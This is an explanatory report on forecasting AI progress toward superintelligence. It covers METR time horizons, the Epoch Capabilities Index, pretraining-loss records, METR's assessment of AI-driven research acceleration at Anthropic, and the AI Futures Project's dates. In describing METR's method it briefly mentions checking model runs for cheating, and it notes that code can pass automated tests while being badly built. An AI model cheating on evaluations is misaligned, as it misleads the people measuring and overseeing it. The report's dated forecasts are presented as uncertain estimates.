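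Effective compute can hide this problem. Forecasters can record a useful discovery afterwards as a gain in efficiency, which makes the trend look smooth. But if a discovery allows something the old methods could not have done with any amount of computation, it has no finite efficiency gain, and forecasters cannot use the average of past gains to predict when it will come. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of these models as rigorously as others test climate models.

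The AI Futures Project no longer bases the compute requirement on biology. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the project's original model used METR's time-horizon measurements to estimate how much more effective compute an automated coder would need. This approach uses evidence about AI systems instead of a guess about brains, but it still requires a guess about the length of task an AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers.

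## Forecasts from measured capabilities

The same amount of training compute can produce models of very different ability, so some forecasters measure ability directly. They test each new model, fit a trend to the results and extend it into the future. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human.

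### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has six main steps:

1. Collect tasks that have clear instructions and a program to score the result. METR uses 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times for each.
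3. Run the AI model on every task six times, with tools, and check for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
5. Find the lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%.
6. Plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic one. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success *p* satisfies

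ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α is larger for more capable models and β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth as long. If we take 16 hours as exact, β is about 0.59, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

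A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

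### From 16 hours to a working month

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and found the same average for the whole period, but faster growth in later years. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Some of that speed came from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although neither model had changed. A doubling time of about 105 days, which lies between the two results, implies 11-fold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier, slower rate.

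A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. The number of doublings needed to get there from 16 hours is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4.

These doublings take just under a year at 105 days each and almost two years at seven months each. The table starts from Mythos Preview's release in April 2026 and also includes results for both ends of METR's interval and for the 80% horizon.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 105 days each | Date at seven months each |
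|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 4.3 | summer 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 55 hours (high end) | 1.6 | autumn 2026 | spring 2027 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.8 | end of 2027 | summer 2029 |

The top row gives the date when a model would succeed half the time at a self-contained software task that a program can score and that takes someone new to the project a month. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, and an experienced employee who already knew the code would finish sooner. So a model with a month-long horizon might not be able to do a month of a programmer's job, let alone a lawyer's.

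Forecasters also have to guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need. One might choose a month and another ten years. The longer horizon takes 6.9 more doublings, which adds two years on the faster trend and four on the slower one.

The trend may also stop being exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) argues that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, and already has on some kinds of task. An agent that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can finish a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling is easier than the last. If the first doubling took 105 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one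 before, infinitely many doublings would take only 105 ÷ 0.1 = 1,050 days, or under three years. Forecasts therefore depend more on small changes in how the doubling time behaves than on the exact starting horizon.

### Why newer models are harder to measure

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. The newest models also fail few of the tasks, so the upper part of the curve depends on a handful of results. In March, METR (2026) noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

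Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a single month-long task would require paying for about 670 hours of professional work.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task really takes, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months on the faster trend. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time and has not been tested.

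A bigger problem is that task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

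Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason to be careful with the fastest trend. GPT-4o, released in the spring of 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than a year later, had a horizon of about an hour. Much of that growth was across the easy stretch, which the best models have now passed.

In November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by reporting results on a larger set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented these results and warned that measurement is becoming more difficult. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer, and some are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing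 exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these also cost more to score because a person has to read the results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many different benchmarks into a single score for each model, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its common form, the method assumes that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

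1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. Two models that never took the same test are then comparable, as long as other tests link them.

The drawback is that the units mean little. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but nobody knows whether a model at 170 would be as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 was beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No score on the index corresponds to human-level AI either, so the index is more useful for detecting changes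 in the speed of progress than for predicting when AI will reach that level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well different curves predict progress on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It first fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

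A single straight line fit progress since 2023 poorly on every measure except WeirdML. Two lines fit the other three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact speed of progress.

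WeirdML may differ because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

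It is also unclear whether the acceleration was a one-time increase or will continue. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist recently separated the ECI results by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company appears to have sped up once. If AI agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, it is odd that OpenAI's looks so similar, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR's study of Anthropic found a similar doubling on an internal version of the index, but it attributes most of the current speed to AI automation. METR had to remove its reasons from the published version, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating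 AI research right now*.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Test scores depend on which tests people write. Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text or code it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next.

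On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of its models' prediction losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies usually keep these figures secret. He argued that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. OpenAI measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts better, on its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-3.5 therefore typically gave the right continuation a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that did the mathematics.

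Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. But the link between a given loss and abilities is guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

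Past gains in ability have not tracked the loss very well either. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, from three and a half minutes to more than three and a half hours.

### Explanations for the faster fall

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results at once. The line bends at almost exactly that time. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all the delayed research and use the computing power it had accumulated. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud and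 GPT-6.2, which would be long enough for this, since outsiders think a very large training run takes three or four months.

If catching up is the whole explanation, the average since GPT-4 is a better guide than either line. The loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 around September 2026, or about 0.043 a year. That is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. At that pace, the loss would reach 0.70 in about 17 months.

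The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that it had little test data, and the record may not correct for a change, made with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the loss of a model that is no worse. If the new method needed 5% fewer fragments for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.96 instead of 0.91, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. This could make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall since then unless OpenAI had changed its method again. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, and the autumn's mathematical results are consistent with a real improvement.

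AI may have begun to speed up research on pretraining, which is the explanation that matters most for forecasts of superintelligence. If so, the steep fall should continue, and perhaps steepen as the models improve. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall should level off over the next few models. Nine months of data is too little to tell these explanations apart, and both could be partly right.

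On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits the idea that OpenAI had fallen behind and caught up. But OpenAI's delays cannot explain why Anthropic sped up too, so some of the acceleration probably has a cause that the two companies share. The levels of the two curves are not comparable because the companies used different test data.

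### Why the measures disagree

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers suggested a reason in a short note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A model's test score depends on how good its predictions are and how well it uses extra output, such as by reasoning at length before it answers. Before 2026, the scores of OpenAI's models could rise because the models learned to use long reasoning, while the loss hardly moved. Since then, better pretraining may have supplied more of the gain. Scores can rise smoothly even if the gains from each source speed up and slow down.

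Loss covers only the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on measures such as the ECI, with almost no change in loss.

A forecaster who believes the indices should therefore not take OpenAI's record as a reason to multiply the speed of AI progress by seven. But the indices could also be missing improvements in judgement, which most benchmarks hardly test. Redwood Research suspects that "taste", meaning good judgement in cases that are not straightforward, comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where developers have used a lot of reinforcement learning. Pretraining has improved perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If Redwood is right and the faster fall in loss is real, the main benefit may be better judgement.

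### Tasks that are easy to check

All these trends are most reliable where a computer can check the answer. As with mathematical proofs, developers can use the checks to train a model, and the model can use them while it works. An agent copying a piece of software can write thousands of tests, run its version against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad early decision does little harm, because the tests eventually expose it.

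In March 2026 Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon on such software tasks, if they needed no new ideas, was between a month and several years. That is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood had previously expected a factor of four, and now thought a factor of more than 100 was plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. A single model can therefore have a horizon of a few hours or a few years, depending on the tasks, and even on the easy tasks its 90% horizon is much shorter.

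Redwood's own trials had the same pattern. It gave AI agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, with an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They could check their results there too, but they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

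METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored automatically. A program may pass every test and still be too badly organised to maintain. METR has also found similar exponential growth in horizons in other fields, from different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

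A kind of work in which the horizon is 1,000 times shorter than in software is ten doublings behind. If every field improves at the same rate, it would reach today's level in software in almost three years on the faster trend and almost six years on the slower one. The delay would be longer if judgement improves more slowly than the skills that computers can check, as Redwood believes it does.

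## Whether automated AI research will bring superintelligence soon

Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends could predict superintelligence much too late if AI starts to speed up AI research. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The term now means rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI systems improving AI.

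AI can start to automate AI research long before any machine surpasses people at everything. It can take over the work one part at a time, such as writing code, planning experiments and interpreting the results. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, this automation produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. In other models, the gains are modest and soon fade. The result depends mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

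### A simple growth model

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and AI has replaced all its human researchers. The AI researchers improve the company's software, meaning its training methods, model designs and data. If they double its efficiency, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers then work on the next improvement, which is usually harder to find than the last.

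The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. If *A* is efficiency and *Q* is cumulative effort, then *A* is proportional to *Q*ʳ.

Suppose the field has done 100 units of research, and the AI researchers take six months to double efficiency for the first time.

- If *r* is 1, the first doubling takes another 100 units of research and the second takes 200. Twice as many researchers are working on the second, so it also takes six months.
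- If *r* is 2, cumulative effort only has to grow by a factor of √2 each time. The first doubling takes 41 units and the second 59, which twice as many researchers finish in 4.2 months.
- If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple each time. The first doubling takes 300 units and the second 1,200, so the second lasts a year even with twice as many researchers.

In general, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

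| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3.0 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| All four | 90 months | 24 months | 15.4 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so *r* must fall eventually. Whether the process reaches superintelligence depends on how many doublings happen before then.

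The model so far assumes that more researchers always means proportionately more research. But researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A common way to allow for this, which Ryan Greenblatt has proposed, is

research effort = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

With a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At an *r* of 1.5, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last, whereas without the limit on chips each would be about 20% shorter.

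The limit is less severe if better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency quadruples the useful labour, research effort rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and the threshold for *r* falls to about 0.9. Companies also keep buying chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that tripling compute every year, about the current rate, would raise research effort 1.6-fold a year even if labour stayed constant. Progress could therefore stay fast for as long as companies kept adding chips, even if the feedback from AI were too weak to sustain itself.

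### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

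METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

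The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the rise since then look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.9 also depends partly on internal models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. A single jump no longer fits when the internal models are added.

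METR's guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI by itself raises the rate of progress to about

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and there are plausible candidates. Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove the industry's earlier acceleration, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

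Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR admits that this leaves the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

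Anthropic's own figures are similar. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. In a securities filing around the start of November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

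AI does not appear to be doing Anthropic's research by itself. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

### How much faster researchers would have to work

To double the overall rate of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why.

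AI improves partly because companies use more training compute, and faster researchers do not change that part. If software normally supplies half of all progress, software progress must triple for the total to double, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Researchers also share a limited amount of experimental compute. If labour and compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes researchers who work nine times as fast. Cotra allows for software progress of two to three times its old rate, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. She then raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She considers this figure very uncertain.

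A tenfold uplift in this sense would achieve far more than a tenfold increase in staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of uplift "serial labour acceleration". A fourfold acceleration means that AI is as useful to the company as having employees who, without AI, did four hours' work in every hour, whether coding, thinking or sitting in meetings. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and some steps cannot start until others finish. In the spring, Redwood's Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold acceleration.

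#### Self-reports and trials

Anthropic's employees do report gains that large. In a March 2026 staff survey, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. By October, the reported multiple had reached twelve in informal polls that staff answered by reacting to a message with emoji.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, however. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own survey, which had lower results, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and about three times as fast (METR, 2026).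 Speed overstates value because people use AI for many tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

Trials, by contrast, have become likely to underestimate how much AI helps. In a later METR study, between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR (2026) treats its result as probably a lower bound.

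#### An estimate from the amount of code

Kwa tried to avoid these problems by starting from output. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa asks how much the researchers' total output must have grown if they chose sensibly how to divide their time. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the standard economic model, uplift is then

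8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The answer hardly depends on how well code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would not produce eight times as much of it unless AI had made writing it extremely quick, which would also free a lot of their time. If nothing could substitute for thinking and planning, code output could have at most doubled, because researchers would have had no use for more.

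AI may, however, write longer code for the same result. The developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though the estimate was very imprecise. If that also applies at Anthropic, the real increase was about 4.4-fold and the uplift was close to two. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's final estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

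The table converts several uplifts into overall progress, using Greenblatt's exponent and assuming that software accounts for half of normal progress. It keeps experimental compute on its usual path and leaves out the effect of easy ideas running out faster, so the last column is probably somewhat too high.

| Researcher uplift | Speed of software research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate for the spring) | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
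| 4 (Anthropic staff in March) | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 4.9 (what METR's estimate would require) | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 (Anthropic staff in October) | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

METR's estimate thus requires roughly twice the uplift that Kwa calculated for the spring. An uplift that large is possible, since Anthropic's models improved a good deal over the summer and AI may also help with work other than coding, but the published evidence does not establish it.

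### Research that AI does by itself

Uplift would be much easier to judge if AI could complete whole research projects. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

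Its agents do less well without direction. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, so the success rate across all the researchers' work would probably be lower.

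But between March and October the odds of success rose almost threefold, from 0.30 to 0.85. If they rise by the same factor every seven months, agents will complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027. A project contains many such tasks, and someone still has to choose them. OpenAI warns that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so it expects overall progress to lag behind measures like these. One bottleneck may be chips, because those that run agents could otherwise run experiments. Some OpenAI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day.

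AI seems to be worse at having good new ideas than at carrying them out. In Redwood Research's trials, agents were poor at finding good ideas for an AI research problem. In an April passage quoted by Kwa, Anthropic described its own acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". AI could therefore make a company's engineering much faster without inventing anything important. A superhuman AI researcher needs both skills, so forecasts of its arrival depend heavily on how fast AI's judgement is improving.

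### The AI Futures Project's model and dates

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed public attempt to turn this feedback into dates. It simulates one company's progress step by step:

1. The company's effective compute determines how much coding its AI can do and how good the AI's research taste is.
2. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one.
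4. What it learns makes the software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
5. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, and the calculation starts again with more capable AI.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters run the simulation many times, each time drawing those inputs at random from probability distributions. The median date for a milestone is the date by which half the runs have reached it.

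The project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. |
| December 2025 | Lifland's median for an automated coder is mid-2032. |
| April 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo each move their median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. |
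| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. |

The rows are not directly comparable, since they cover different milestones and *AI 2027* was a scenario rather than a median forecast, but the direction of each change is clear. The dates moved later in December 2025 mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. METR's report contradicts this assumption, and Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single reason for their November forecast. They calculate that a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although events in 2025 had moved more slowly than that scenario predicted. In the August version of their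 model, such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
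| Extend the growth in uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further feedback and because AI already has good research taste in most of the surviving runs, typically equal to a median human researcher's. Its date moves later if the runs must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the surviving runs then improve more slowly.

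The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's data, so one mistake could make them all too early. The filtered model also treats the 1.7 as certain. Suppose instead that a forecaster begins with a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. She thinks METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After reading the report, she should give it a probability of

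(0.04 × 0.70) ÷ (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.10) ≈ 23%.

If she thought METR would be wrong in this way only 2% of the time, she would get 59%. Someone who trusted the AI Futures Model in August therefore has to trust METR a great deal to accept the November dates. She could also decide that the model was wrong all along. Lifland and colleagues are considering that possibility, but they describe their analysis of where the model went wrong as highly preliminary.

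All the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, a little later than the group's date for a superhuman one, although OpenAI knows its own research far better than outsiders do. TED-AI would require a further step, which a superhuman AI researcher would not guarantee.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later reconsidered. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

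#### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has probably been adding experimental compute faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips to test their ideas. Using Greenblatt's model, he calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, so the rest of a 1.9-fold speed-up would be a factor of about 1.5 (1.9 ÷ 1.24). A week later, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimated that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if experimental compute grew in proportion to the uplift.

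Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company doesn't publish how much compute goes to experiments. Its total spending on compute has grown quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But Tadepalli's explanation requires growth in experimental compute to have sped up. Steady fourfold annual growth in total spending would not explain a change of pace, and much of that spending goes on serving customers.

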